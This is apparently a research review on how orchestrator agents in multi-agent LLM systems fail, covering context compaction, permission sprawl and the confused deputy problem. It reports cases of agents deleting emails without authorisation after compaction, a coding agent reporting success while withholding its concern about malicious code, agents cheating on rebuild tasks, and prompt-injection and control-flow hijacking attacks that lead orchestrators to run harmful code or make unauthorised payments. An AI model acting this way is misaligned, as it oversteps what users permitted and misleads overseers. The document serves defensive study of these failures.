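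After a failure, the smart-home system in *HearthNet* (2026) sorts tasks into confirmed, in-flight and blocked, and closes the confirmed ones. It reissues an in-flight task only if another working agent can do it and can get a new lease. Otherwise it queues the task for another attempt or refers it to a person. In the purchasing example, B's five corrections would be confirmed and A's order would be in flight. The supplier's records would show that the order had gone through, so the new orchestrator could close that task too.

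Resuming a run from a saved state can repeat an action. Khan found that, in both versions of LangGraph, an action placed before an approval request in the same step ran again when the run resumed. If that action were a payment, the customer would pay twice. Giving each intended action a unique number prevents this if the receiving service does not process the same number twice.

Scheduled jobs need a separate check. The background scripts in *Agents of Chaos* would have kept running even if their agent had stopped. An expired lease would block a job that needed a protected service, but not one that only wrote to a local file. The supervisor therefore has to either keep a list of the jobs and processes each run creates or contain the whole run in a virtual machine it can shut down.

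### People as the last check

Some decisions still need a person, such as whether to undo a correct but unwanted order. But people can't watch every run. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers who face a stream of requests come to trust the system too much and eventually approve requests by reflex. They recommend leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules and setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds that maximum, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

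Reviewers also need the authority to pause a run, revoke access and roll back actions, since otherwise they can approve work but not intervene in it. An organisation can test its oversight by planting known errors among the requests and measuring how many the reviewers catch under their normal workload.

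## What happens as context piles up in the orchestrator?

An orchestrator's context grows throughout the run, while a worker's context usually ends with its task. The orchestrator's context accumulates the user's request, every version of the plan, every assignment and every worker's report.

Suppose an orchestrator starts five new workers each round, and each worker reads 30,000 tokens of web pages and returns a 2,000-token report. After one round, the orchestrator's context has grown by 10,000 tokens, less than any worker's. After four rounds, it has grown by 40,000 tokens and is longer than any worker's. If the workers returned everything they had read, it would grow by 150,000 tokens per round.

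An orchestrator's decisions can get worse long before it runs out of room in its context window. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Subagents* describes two ways this happens: context pollution, where noisy intermediate output buries useful information, and context rot, where performance declines as the conversation fills with less relevant details.

The orchestrator can also collect more private data than any single task requires. Suppose a company's orchestrator arranges an employee's move to another city. One worker reports the employee's salary, another a medical reason for the move, and a third the new home address. Each worker needs only one of these facts, but the orchestrator receives all three, and a single mistaken or manipulated message could reveal them together. A larger context window lets more private data build up in one place.

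### How often the orchestrator is at fault

*Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) first looked at who caused failures in four systems that used GPT-4o as the orchestrator. The systems handled research, programming, web browsing and document retrieval. Human annotators attributed each failure either to the orchestrator's planning and choice of workers or to a worker's use of its tools. Workers caused only 32.4% of the failures. The orchestrator's share ranged from about 64% in web browsing to 79% in document retrieval, where it often failed to reconcile conflicting reports. Orchestrators also commonly lost track of the state of the task, then repeated steps or stopped too early.

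These shares may make the orchestrator look worse than it is. With only two categories, annotators had to choose one even when a worker's vague report led to a bad plan. Zhu and colleagues add that an orchestrator does extra reasoning when it works around a worker's error, which partly explains its higher share. The attribution study also doesn't separate failures caused by a long context from plans that were bad from the start.

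### A formula for the orchestrator's uncertainty

In the main experiment, the orchestrator had seven workers and a limit of 20 steps per task. The researchers built 679 tasks by working backwards from known answers, so they could check each intermediate step. In one example, the orchestrator has to get one worker to recognise the film *The White Ribbon* from its poster, another to find the director and the director's year of birth, and a third to add the film to a playlist. A task counts as a success only if every step is correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the most tasks, at 44%, and no model got more than 61% of the steps right.

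Zhu and colleagues then modelled the orchestrator's uncertainty about which worker to call next. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that it calls worker *i*, the scheduling entropy in bits is

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

The entropy is 0 bits if the orchestrator is certain to call one particular worker, and 1 bit if two workers are equally likely. The maximum for seven workers is log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, when all of them are equally likely. The researchers describe the entropy after *t* steps with this formula:

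H(t) = A e^(−γt) sin(ωt + φ) + β ln(t + 1) + H₀

- The term with the sine describes swings in uncertainty as the orchestrator explores ways to do the task. A sets their initial size, γ how fast they fade, ω how quickly they alternate, and φ where in the swing the run begins.
- The term β ln(t + 1) describes uncertainty that grows as context accumulates. A model with a higher β is more sensitive to the growing history.
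- H₀ is the model's baseline uncertainty, whatever the task or history.

At the sixth step, ln(t + 1) is about 1.95. The context term is then about 1.7 bits for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the lowest β of the six models in the fit (0.87), and about 2.7 bits for DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the highest (1.37).

The formula can hold only for a small number of steps, because entropy can't exceed 2.8 bits while the logarithmic context term grows without limit. DeepSeek's context term alone passes that maximum at step 7, and Claude's would pass it at step 25. The other terms could offset this growth for a while, but not indefinitely, because the swings fade and H₀ is constant.

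Zhu and colleagues fitted the formula to the first six steps. It has six adjustable numbers, so if they used one average per step, a close fit would prove little. They also fitted it to 12-step runs with compressed memory, where β was 0.49. In those runs, steps with higher entropy succeeded less often (correlation −0.73). But two quantities that both drift as a run gets longer will correlate even if neither affects the other.

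It is also unclear how much of the entropy reflects confusion. In the paper's chart, which combines all the tested models, one worker received 67.7% of the first calls and another 30.0%. By the sixth step, the most frequently called worker received only 21.6%. The researchers interpret this spread as growing uncertainty. But many tasks may start the same way and then need different workers, so even an orchestrator that always chose the right worker could produce it.

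Accumulated context does not seem to be the whole problem. DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy fell from 92% to 22% at the second step, when little context had built up.

### Long reports or wrong reports?

A further test separated the amount of context from its quality. Zhu and colleagues replaced the workers' outputs with correct evidence, so the history still grew but no longer contained the workers' errors. β fell from 0.47 to 0.16. They also fitted the formula under other conditions:

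| Condition | β | Context term at step 6, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Workers' outputs replaced with correct evidence | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Errors added deliberately | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| File operations | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Calls to software services (APIs) | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Real services instead of simulated results | 0.68 | 1.32 |

The clean-context result suggests that wrong or confusing reports cause much of the damage. If so, adding errors should have raised β, but it lowered β. Instead, A rose from 3.16 to 9.85, so the formula doesn't cleanly separate task difficulty from context difficulty. The baseline β is also well below the values for the six models in the main fit, so these figures are best compared only with each other.

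The near-zero value for API calls is encouraging for designs that use short, structured reports, because API results have the same form. But the API tasks may also have been easier to assign.

The orchestrator also adds to its own context by writing out its reasoning before each decision. When Zhu and colleagues switched GPT-5 from high to low reasoning effort, it used about 69% fewer tokens and its step success rose from 0.251 to 0.302. They argue that the model's own reasoning competes with instructions and reports for its attention. This explanation is plausible but not established, because they didn't measure attention.

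However, Anthropic found in 2025 that extended thinking improved instruction-following and efficiency in its research system, where the lead agent uses it to plan. A developer would have to test the actual task with extended thinking on and off.

### Do newer models cope better?

The newest models in Zhu and colleagues' study are from 2025, and some weaknesses of that generation have already disappeared. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit, which some people called "context anxiety". Anthropic added context resets to the harness to prevent this. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have the problem, so the resets were no longer useful.

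*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studies compaction, in which a model summarises the history and continues from the summary. It tested newer models on long programming and research tasks. The harness triggered compaction once the context reached a set size, between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same at every compaction threshold tested. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window, was more sensitive to the threshold. On PaperBench, a test of replicating machine-learning papers, it scored 0.38 when compaction began at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when compaction began at 260,000 or later.

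Deleting old reasoning before each summary lowered GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43 but did not lower the other two models' scores. So an orchestrator's past reasoning can be useful information as well as clutter.

These single agents could recover most of what a summary left out by rereading their own files. An orchestrator that receives only reports of the work has less to reread. Salle and colleagues left comparing compaction with separate worker agents for future research. Their results suggest that newer models tolerate repeated summaries better, but don't show how well those models direct workers over a long run.

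### Keeping text out of the orchestrator's context

The research system that Anthropic described in June 2025 combines several remedies. The lead agent saves its plan to external memory before research begins, because the system cuts off a context that exceeds 200,000 tokens and the plan might otherwise be lost. The lead agent then starts three to five workers at once, and the unhelpful web pages they read stay in their contexts rather than filling its own.

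A worker with a separate context starts with only the information in its assignment. Early versions of Anthropic's lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker investigated the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others duplicated each other's research on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic now has the lead agent give each worker an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. These longer assignments take up space in the lead agent's context, though far less than the workers' search results would.

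On Anthropic's internal research test, a lead agent with workers scored 90.2% higher than a single agent. The gain can't be attributed to separate contexts alone, because the multi-agent system also uses more tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores.

Anthropic also recommends letting workers save large results as files and return only a reference. Suppose a worker writes a 40-page market analysis. The orchestrator receives the file's name and a two-line description, and passes the name to the worker that writes the final report. That worker reads the original rather than the orchestrator's summary, which could distort the findings. But the orchestrator may accept a bad analysis because the description sounds good. Another agent could also change the file after the orchestrator has approved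 it, unless the software keeps versions.

In the 2025 system, the lead agent waited for each group of workers to finish and couldn't steer them while they worked. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), a lead agent can now check back with its workers partway through, and each worker remembers what it has done. This makes short reports from workers less risky, because the lead agent can ask for a missing detail instead of starting a new worker.

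A lead agent can also hand the coordination to a program. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* describes "dynamic workflows," in which the agent writes a program that runs many workers in phases and passes results between them. According to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, only the final answer then enters the model's context. But the program can catch only the problems its code checks for. If one worker reports that a database contains 40 customers and another reports 40,000, an orchestrator reading both reports might investigate, while a program without a suitable check would pass both figures on. The lead agent also can't send these workers follow-up questions.

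Developers should check that contexts are separate. In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user compared two computers with the same setup. On one, 360 workers each started with a copy of a long conversation, while on the other, 352 workers ran in a new session. The first used 2.6 times as much of its allowance. This is one user's audit, but it would be easy to repeat.

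Agents with separate contexts can still share data. In Anthropic's system, all the agents share a filesystem, a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) and stored credentials. In one example from the documentation, a research worker can connect to the code-hosting service GitHub but the lead agent can't. The worker could still put private code in its report or save it in a shared file.

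To protect private data, a developer has to limit what the reports and shared files contain. In the example of the employee's move, the payroll worker could answer "within the relocation budget: yes" instead of reporting the salary. The orchestrator then couldn't detect whether the worker had looked up the wrong employee, so the payroll software would have to check for that.

### The instructions that summaries lose

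A long run may still need compaction even if the workers' reports are short. Anthropic's documentation describes compaction as producing a "high-fidelity summary", but Anthropic's *A harness for every task* warns that every round of summarising loses information, including instructions not to do something.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how this can cause harm in *Lost in Context Compaction*. Their experiment followed a February 2026 report that an OpenClaw agent had deleted emails belonging to Meta's AI alignment director, despite an instruction to confirm before acting. They asked an agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to suggest emails for deletion and added "don't act until I tell you to". The harness compacted the context once it exceeded 100,000 tokens. The user then told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletions.

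In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction, but it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them afterwards. The compaction summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%).

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found almost the same rate across seven models. Agents broke a rule in 38% of episodes where compaction had removed it and in none where it survived. Losing a rule increased violations much more for an organisation's own policies than for widely shared safety norms. This makes sense because a model may have learned in training not to reveal a password, but it can know a company's refund policy only from the context.

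Across a larger set of tests, the summarising methods Wang and colleagues tried kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. Most of those methods used small or open-weight models, and the researchers inserted many of the constraints into long conversations they had stitched together. Salle and colleagues found smaller losses in a sample of real Claude Code programming sessions, where summaries kept about 81% of 269 constraints.

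In those sessions, the summaries dropped 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. The agent's files also show what it has built, but not what the user told it to avoid.

Repeated compaction makes this worse because each summary builds on the last. In ProgramBench, agents rebuild an existing program under three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73, although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints.

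Agents in that test began cheating before the first compaction, so the lost rules do not explain why they started. An agent that was already breaking a rule may even have had less reason to include that rule in the summary.

A worker with a separate context has the same problem from its first step, because it never receives the user's original message. A prohibition reaches the worker only if the orchestrator includes it in the assignment. If the orchestrator's summary has lost the rule, every worker it starts afterwards will lack the rule too.

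The most direct remedy is to keep rules out of the text that the model summarises. Wang and colleagues used a small language model to read each user message, copy any constraints into a separate list and attach that list to the summary. The list kept over 90% of the constraints. When agents had to choose between two answers, one of which broke the rule, they chose the permitted answer about 54% of the time with ordinary summaries and 93% to 96% of the time with the list. In Chen's tests, keeping the rule in a fixed place took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to 0%. In a multi-agent system, the harness could attach the same list to every assignment.

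However, an agent can break a rule that is in its context. When Wang and colleagues repeated the email instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. The harness should also block irreversible actions until the user approves them.

### Losing track of where a claim came from

Reid and colleagues list information loss between agents among the main ways multi-agent systems fail. A claim can lose its source as agents pass it along. Suppose a worker reads on a supplier's website that delivery takes six weeks. The worker reports that "the supplier promises delivery in six weeks", and the orchestrator shortens this to "delivery takes six weeks" in its summary. Each version is a reasonable shortening of the last, but a sales promise is now recorded as a fact. If the claim had come from an attacker's web page, the orchestrator would no longer have a reason to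 distrust it.

In an example run from Zhu and colleagues, the orchestrator left the year out of a result it saved. A worker had read a table of a company's wholesale locations by region for 2018 and 2017. The orchestrator recorded "Europe=4928, Total=12226" in its task list, and another worker correctly calculated Europe's share as 40.31%. The entry was enough for that question, but without the year, an orchestrator that later needed to compare 2018 with 2017 could easily use the wrong figure. The orchestrator was also instructed to treat intermediate results as true unless there was a clear sign of an error.

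A structured report can prevent some of this by giving each claim fields for the source, the date, the exact location in the document and whether anyone has checked it. The report gets longer, and a worker can still fill in a field incorrectly. The citation agent in Anthropic's research system can catch claims that have lost their source, but it runs after the lead agent has used them to decide what to research next.

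### Ledgers and logs

An external task ledger is a record kept outside the conversation of the current plan, each task's status and where its results are stored. Magentic-One keeps one alongside its progress ledger. The orchestrator can read the ledger at each step instead of reconstructing the state of the work from a long history. But if the orchestrator marks an unfinished task as complete, later decisions will rely on that error even after the original report has left the context.

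The orchestrator in Zhu and colleagues' experiments already had such a ledger and condensed each worker's output before recording it. These measures did not prevent the failures, and the experiments did not test an orchestrator without them, so how much they helped is unknown.

A full log preserves details that a summary leaves out. In Anthropic's newer system, the harness stores every event of a session outside the context window and can retrieve any part of it later. The log also helps an investigator find out where a claim came from. But a complete record does not necessarily improve the agent's work. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it, no model did measurably better than with an ordinary summary. GPT-5.3-Codex's average score on PaperBench fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

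An agent looks something up only if it has a reason to, and if a prohibition has dropped out of its context, it may have no sign that anything is missing. Standing rules and unfinished tasks therefore belong in the short text that the harness includes at every step, while old search results can stay in the log until an agent needs them.

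## How does an orchestrator come to hold too much authority?

An orchestrator usually gets too much authority because developers give it the permissions it needs for many different tasks and rarely revoke them. Its central position also gives it control over which workers act and whose answers count. Both can happen without an attacker or an orchestrator that tries to gain power.

### How permissions add up

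Suppose a company uses one orchestrator for four office tasks:

| Task | Permissions the task needs |
|---|---|
| Summarise invoices | Read the inbox, read the accounts |
| Pay approved invoices | Read the accounts, make payments |
| Set up new employees | Read personnel files, create user accounts |
| Send the newsletter | Read the customer list, send email outside the company |

If the developer gives the orchestrator credentials for all its tasks at setup, it holds seven permissions. Each task in the table uses two, so the other five are surplus while that task runs. In general, if *P*ᵢ is the set of permissions that task *i* needs, an orchestrator set up this way for *n* tasks holds the union *P*₁ ∪ *P*₂ ∪ … ∪ *P*ₙ. Each new task either enlarges the union or leaves it unchanged.

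The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of permissions. Seven permissions form 21 pairs, and the four tasks need only four of them. One of the other 17 pairs combines reading personnel files with sending email outside the company, which is enough to leak the files, although nobody at the company decided that any agent should be able to do that.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, explains why developers give agents more tools than they need. An agent is useful because it can choose its tools as it works, so nobody knows in advance which ones a task will require. That tempts developers to provide a broad set at the start. This argument is plausible, but it includes no measurement of how large the surplus is in real companies.

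Permissions can also outlast the reason for them. An access token may remain valid after the task is complete. An agent approved to read calendars may later gain access to email or payments. A tool's operator can expand what the agent can do by changing the tool, without any change to the agent's own code. Frequent approval requests can make this worse, because tired users choose "remember my approval" and turn a single decision into a standing permission.

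Most credentials are also much less specific than the tasks they are used for. OAuth, a widely used standard for letting one program act on a user's behalf in another, describes permissions with short labels such as `files.read`. As Surapani and colleagues point out, such a label doesn't specify which documents the task concerns, what the agent may do with them or when the task ends. "Read the accounts" in the table could therefore cover every record the company has kept.

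Giving credentials to the workers instead doesn't remove the orchestrator's excess authority, because the orchestrator can still direct the workers. It can effectively use every permission they hold, even if it has none of its own.

### Who acts, whose answer counts and when the work is done

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) divides an orchestrator's control into four decisions: who receives the work, who checks it, whose recommendation the orchestrator adopts, and who may carry out the action. In the paper's test systems, the orchestrator cannot inspect or change files itself, but it authorises the worker that makes each change. It therefore has nearly complete control over how workers use their permissions, despite having almost none of its own.

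Many companies require one employee to approve a payment and another to make it. An orchestrator often makes all the corresponding decisions itself. If it wrongly trusts a worker, that same mistake may lead it to give the worker the job, choose a weak check, accept the result and declare the task complete.

Worker agents offer little resistance to an orchestrator's instructions. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models that resisted a malicious instruction from a user carried out the same instruction when it came from another agent.

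A worker usually sees only its own assignment, so it lacks the information it would need to object. The instruction "Pay invoice 4471" looks the same whether the user approved the payment or the orchestrator got the idea from an email. The orchestrator's message is likely to be the only sign of approval the worker gets.

### The confused deputy

A program can misuse its authority even when no language model is involved. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in its home directory, so the company gave it permission to write files in that directory, which also held the billing records.

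Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. Its user authorised it to write the debugging output, and Tymshare authorised it to write the statistics. When it opened a file, it could not specify which authority it was using. The code for writing debugging output had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission.

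A special check for the billing file would not have solved the problem, because other files in the directory were sensitive too, and some users might have had a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a command that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. An orchestrator with seven permissions for four tasks has the same difficulty on a larger scale.

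Surapani and colleagues identify three ways in which agents differ from Hardy's compiler. The decision to act comes from a model whose output depends on its prompt and can vary. Authority is spread over people, companies, agents and services. The harmful request may be a sentence in a document, whereas Tymshare's user typed a file name into a field meant for file names.

### A payment that nobody authorised

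Surapani and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented case involving invoices:

1. A user authorises an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains text from an untrusted sender.
3. The text asks for something else, such as a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance worker and leaves out the limit that the task was read-only.
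5. The finance worker's tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
6. The payment service confirms the caller's identity but has no way to tell that the request came from an email and went beyond what the user allowed.

The limit was lost at step 4. Before that, the orchestrator had read a suspicious message, but nothing had happened. After that, no other part of the system had enough information to refuse. The worker had an assignment from its orchestrator, the tool had a valid credential, and the service recognised the caller.

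At that step, the orchestrator mistook a sentence in an email for work to assign, and it left the user's read-only restriction out of the assignment. Including the restriction might not have prevented the payment, because the finance worker would still have had to notice that the payment violated it and refuse. A read-only credential would have blocked the payment even if both agents had been misled.

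The orchestrator also had surplus permissions, since summarising invoices doesn't require access to a finance worker that can pay them. It had this access only because it also served other tasks. Without it, the orchestrator couldn't have passed the email's request to a worker able to carry it out.

### A false report that redirects the system

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested an attack of this kind on real software. A worker opens a web page or file whose hostile content imitates routine status information, and reports that content as the result of its work. The orchestrator treats it as an ordinary obstacle and directs another worker, which can run code, to deal with it. The researchers call this control-flow hijacking, because it changes which agent acts next, and describe it as a case of the confused deputy problem.

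The researchers tested three arrangements of agents in AutoGen and one each in CrewAI and MetaGPT, all open-source frameworks, with up to four models from OpenAI and Google. In the main web experiment, they ran each combination of arrangement and model 60 times, with ten runs for every pairing of two wordings of the user's request and three versions of the hostile content. An attack counted as successful if the system tried to run the harmful code. The researchers had modified the agent that runs code so that it recorded the attempt and stopped.

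The researchers report average attack success rates of 45% to 64% for the five arrangements. Those averages don't match the individual results in the same table, whose unweighted means run from about 49% to 77%. Results for individual combinations ranged from 2% to 100%, so a single average is a poor guide to any particular system.

A model's refusals in a chat are poor evidence of what a system built from that model will do. When a user openly asked for the malicious action, systems using GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never carried it out. Under the attack, systems using the same model tried to run the harmful code in 58% to 90% of runs, depending on the arrangement. Older attacks, which plant direct commands in a document, succeeded at most 1% of the time.

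In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised that the code was malicious and added warnings to it, but it reported success to the orchestrator without passing on the concern. The orchestrator, which decided whether to run the code, then ordered the agent to run it.

In these tests, the more capable orchestrator was usually more vulnerable to attack. Triedman and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini as CrewAI's orchestrator, using the same worker model each time. The attack succeeded more often with GPT-4o in seven of eight comparisons. They suggest that a stronger model is better at completing attacks with many steps, just as it is better at legitimate tasks.

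In one AutoGen run, the system described the harmless file it had been assigned, then explored the rest of the folder, found one of the researchers' attack files and ran it. The task needed only one file, but the system had access to all of them.

These are early results from 2024 models. The researchers kept the frameworks close to their default settings, and every system they tested could run code. Newer models and frameworks may resist this attack much better, or may fail against improved versions of it. The attack also worked without an orchestrator. In one AutoGen arrangement where the agents took turns in a fixed order, it succeeded in 60% to 100% of runs, depending on the model.

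### Answers that no other agent checked

An orchestrator can rely too heavily on one answer even when there is no attacker. Bappy and colleagues studied 147 recorded runs in which people had already labelled 836 errors. They report that in 78 runs (53.1%), the orchestrator accepted a single worker's answer as authoritative without cross-checking it. The annotators had rated 97.3% of these errors as high-impact.

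The denominator is all 147 runs, many of which had no orchestrator. The runs come from a collection that Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues built from two benchmarks in *TRAIL* (2025). In the runs from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, a manager agent delegated work to a search agent. In the runs from SWE-Bench, which tests bug fixing in real software projects, one agent worked alone. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), which uses the same collection, counts 117 GAIA runs out of 148. The percentages in Bappy and colleagues' paper imply that they used 116 of the GAIA runs and 31 from SWE-Bench.

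An orchestrator can't accept a worker's answer in a run with only one agent. The pattern occurred in 47 of the 116 GAIA runs (41%) if all 31 SWE-Bench runs were among the 78, and in 78 (67%) if none were. Even the GAIA runs had only one search agent, so the manager could not compare answers from different workers, though it could have asked for another search or looked for a second source.

The only example that Bappy and colleagues give is a different kind of error, in which the orchestrator relied on its own memory rather than a worker's report. It planned four retrieval steps, carried out none of them, and answered at the second step with the words "I know from the literature". This is better evidence that the orchestrator can end the work early, since no other agent could insist on the missing searches.

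The traces come from benchmark runs, although Bappy and colleagues call them "production traces". Deshpande and colleagues also added constraints to the SWE-Bench agent's instructions to induce errors. The 53.1% is therefore evidence that unchecked answers were common in this collection, but it doesn't estimate how often orchestrators in companies accept a worker's answer unchecked.

They also simulated an attack on a ten-agent system by inserting false plans and fake approvals from reviewing agents. The orchestrator committed to them without verification in 79% to 83% of runs, depending on the model. They conclude that the system's structure matters more than the model, but they tested three models in only one structure, so they couldn't observe the effect of changing it. The figures should also be treated with caution because the paper calls a different attack the most effective, despite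 reporting lower success rates for it.

### When a worker's label outweighs the evidence

Mao and colleagues studied whether an orchestrator stops trusting a worker once another worker contradicts that worker. Their benchmark, TrustFork, has 1,890 tasks based on 30 risky situations, such as a web page with hidden instructions or a disk-cleaning tool that deletes too much. Each task has an orchestrator and four workers. One worker receives a risky private goal, and the other three try to help the user.

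Each worker has a label, which may show its model, its capability tier or whether it belongs to the same model family as the orchestrator. The orchestrator sees true labels in some tasks, false labels in others, and no labels in others. The researchers tested eight orchestrator models in three harnesses, 16 systems in total, and obtained 27,826 valid runs.

The main result covers only the runs in which evidence from another worker contradicted the risky worker. Across the 16 systems, the orchestrator still adopted the risky worker's recommendation or let it govern an action in 48.0% to 100.0% of those runs. The average was 72.0%, with each system weighted equally regardless of how many relevant runs it had.

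The paper doesn't report how many relevant runs each system had, but it classifies 760 runs as cases in which a worker's authority persisted after contradiction. If this count uses the same definition as the main result, there were only about a thousand relevant runs in total, or about 66 per system, so the 100% for Kimi K2.6 could be based on fairly few runs.

The risky worker determined the action in about 20% to 22% of tasks, depending on the harness, so a rate of 72% doesn't mean that 72% of tasks ended badly. Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.6 had the two highest rates of following a contradicted worker, at 92% and 100%, but the lowest scores for final harm among the eight systems that used the OpenCode harness.

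One possible reason is that an orchestrator can adopt a risky worker's answer without acting on its dangerous part. In one run, Kimi K3 relied mainly on the risky worker's response about whether to copy an outside code repository, but still refused to copy it and asked the user for a verifiable address.

Other runs caused damage. In one, the user wanted a script made read-only, and the first worker changed it correctly. The orchestrator asked a second worker to verify the change. Following a planted note, that worker gave every user write access to a configuration file, then reported that the check was clean. The orchestrator relied on the report and left the file exposed. It had assigned the check to a worker that could change file permissions, and no one reviewed what that worker did.

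Labels affected which workers the orchestrator consulted. In the OpenCode systems, it obtained the risky worker's response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true and 74.6% when they were reversed. Mao and colleagues attribute the difference to the label, but in the paired examples they print, the set of worker models also changed, so the label may not explain all of it.

Consulting all four workers, instead of letting the orchestrator choose how many to consult, cut the adoption of unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5%, but the share of tasks in which the risk spread was only about five percentage points lower. With all four consulted, a safer response was available in 84.0% of the tasks where some worker recommended a dangerous action, but it decided the outcome in only 25.0%. The extra responses often supported the risky worker as well as contradicting it.

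Some of the failures came from the harness rather than the orchestrator's judgement, because the orchestrator never received a safer response to consider. Even when the harness had started every requested worker, a safer response reached the orchestrator in 65.6% of tasks in OpenCode but only 20.0% in OpenClaw.

A language model judged the runs. On 96 runs that experts also reviewed, it agreed with them 92.7% of the time about whether the orchestrator had followed a contradicted worker. This agreement is high enough to trust the general pattern, but not small differences between systems. The study shows how orchestrators respond to bad advice but not how often they receive it, because one worker in every task was risky by design.

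### Formal authority and actual influence

A worker with very few permissions can steer an orchestrator with wide ones. In Triedman and colleagues' experiments, the worker that read web pages didn't need permission to run code, because its report led the orchestrator to use an agent that had it. The orchestrator kept the formal authority to assign work, but the web page had the actual influence over what happened.

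A list of permissions is therefore a poor guide to risk. In the office example, if an email misleads a worker that can only read the inbox, and that worker's report misleads the orchestrator, the sender may be able to bring about payments, new user accounts or outgoing emails. The email's possible effects depend on everything the orchestrator can direct, not just on what the first worker is allowed to do.

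Acting early can also give a worker influence. When all four TrustFork workers responded and contradicting evidence arrived, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator corrected its decision before the first action, and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards. Once a worker had completed a dangerous action, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases, even though the orchestrator still had the authority to change its decision.

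An investigator who checks only which agent gave the order could blame the wrong one. In the invoice case, the log would show that the orchestrator instructed a finance worker and that the payment used a valid credential. To find the cause, the investigator would have to trace the instruction back to the email.

### An orchestrator that seeks power is a separate problem

These studies show orchestrators that have too much authority or follow bad advice when using it. They don't test whether an orchestrator would try to gain authority for itself. In the office example, the developer grants every permission. In the hijacking experiments, the orchestrator is trying to finish the user's task and treats a false report as an obstacle. Surapani and colleagues assume that language models are unreliable judges of what they are allowed to do, not that they are malicious.

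TrustFork gives some workers the goal of seeking authority, but never gives it to the orchestrator. A worker with this goal presents itself confidently to win important assignments. In the OpenCode systems, the risk spread less often with these workers (23.9% of tasks) than with workers that pursued the attack directly (29.2%).

Testing for power-seeking would require a different experiment. Researchers could offer an orchestrator permissions that its task clearly doesn't need, with no text urging it to take them, and record how often it requests or keeps them. They would also have to rule out the simpler explanation that the orchestrator misjudged what the task required.

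## How can an orchestrator's authority be limited?

The most basic limit on an orchestrator is attenuated delegation, which means passing on a task with no more permissions than the delegator had, and normally fewer. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, states this as a formula, as part of a design for enforcing rules on agents while they run. If *p*₀ is the user who starts a task and *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the agents that pass it along, the authority at depth *k* is

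authₖ = authority(*p*₀) ∩ authority(*p*₁) ∩ … ∩ authority(*p*ₖ).

The symbol ∩ means intersection, so the result contains only the permissions that every member of the chain has. Adding another agent can remove permissions but can't add any.

### The invoice case as a set calculation

In the invoice case, a user asked only for a summary, but text in an email led the orchestrator to ask a finance worker for a payment. Suppose these were the permissions:

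| Member of the chain | Permissions |
|---|---|
| User, for this task | {read inbox} |
| Orchestrator | {read inbox, send, pay} |
| Finance worker | {read ledger, pay} |

The user and the orchestrator share only {read inbox}. The finance worker can't read the inbox, so the intersection of all three sets is empty. In Besanson's design, an empty intersection aborts the workflow, so the payment never happens. Both agents can make payments, but the user never granted that permission. If the finance worker could also read the inbox, the intersection would be {read inbox}, which still doesn't allow a payment.

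The result depends on what the user's set contains. If the user were an accountant and the software entered everything an accountant may do, the set would be {read inbox, pay}. The intersection would be {pay}, and the payment would go through. The set must therefore contain only what the user granted for this task, so something has to translate "summarise my invoices" into {read inbox}. Surapani and colleagues note that the field has no settled way to describe a task's scope that is precise enough for software and clear enough for users.

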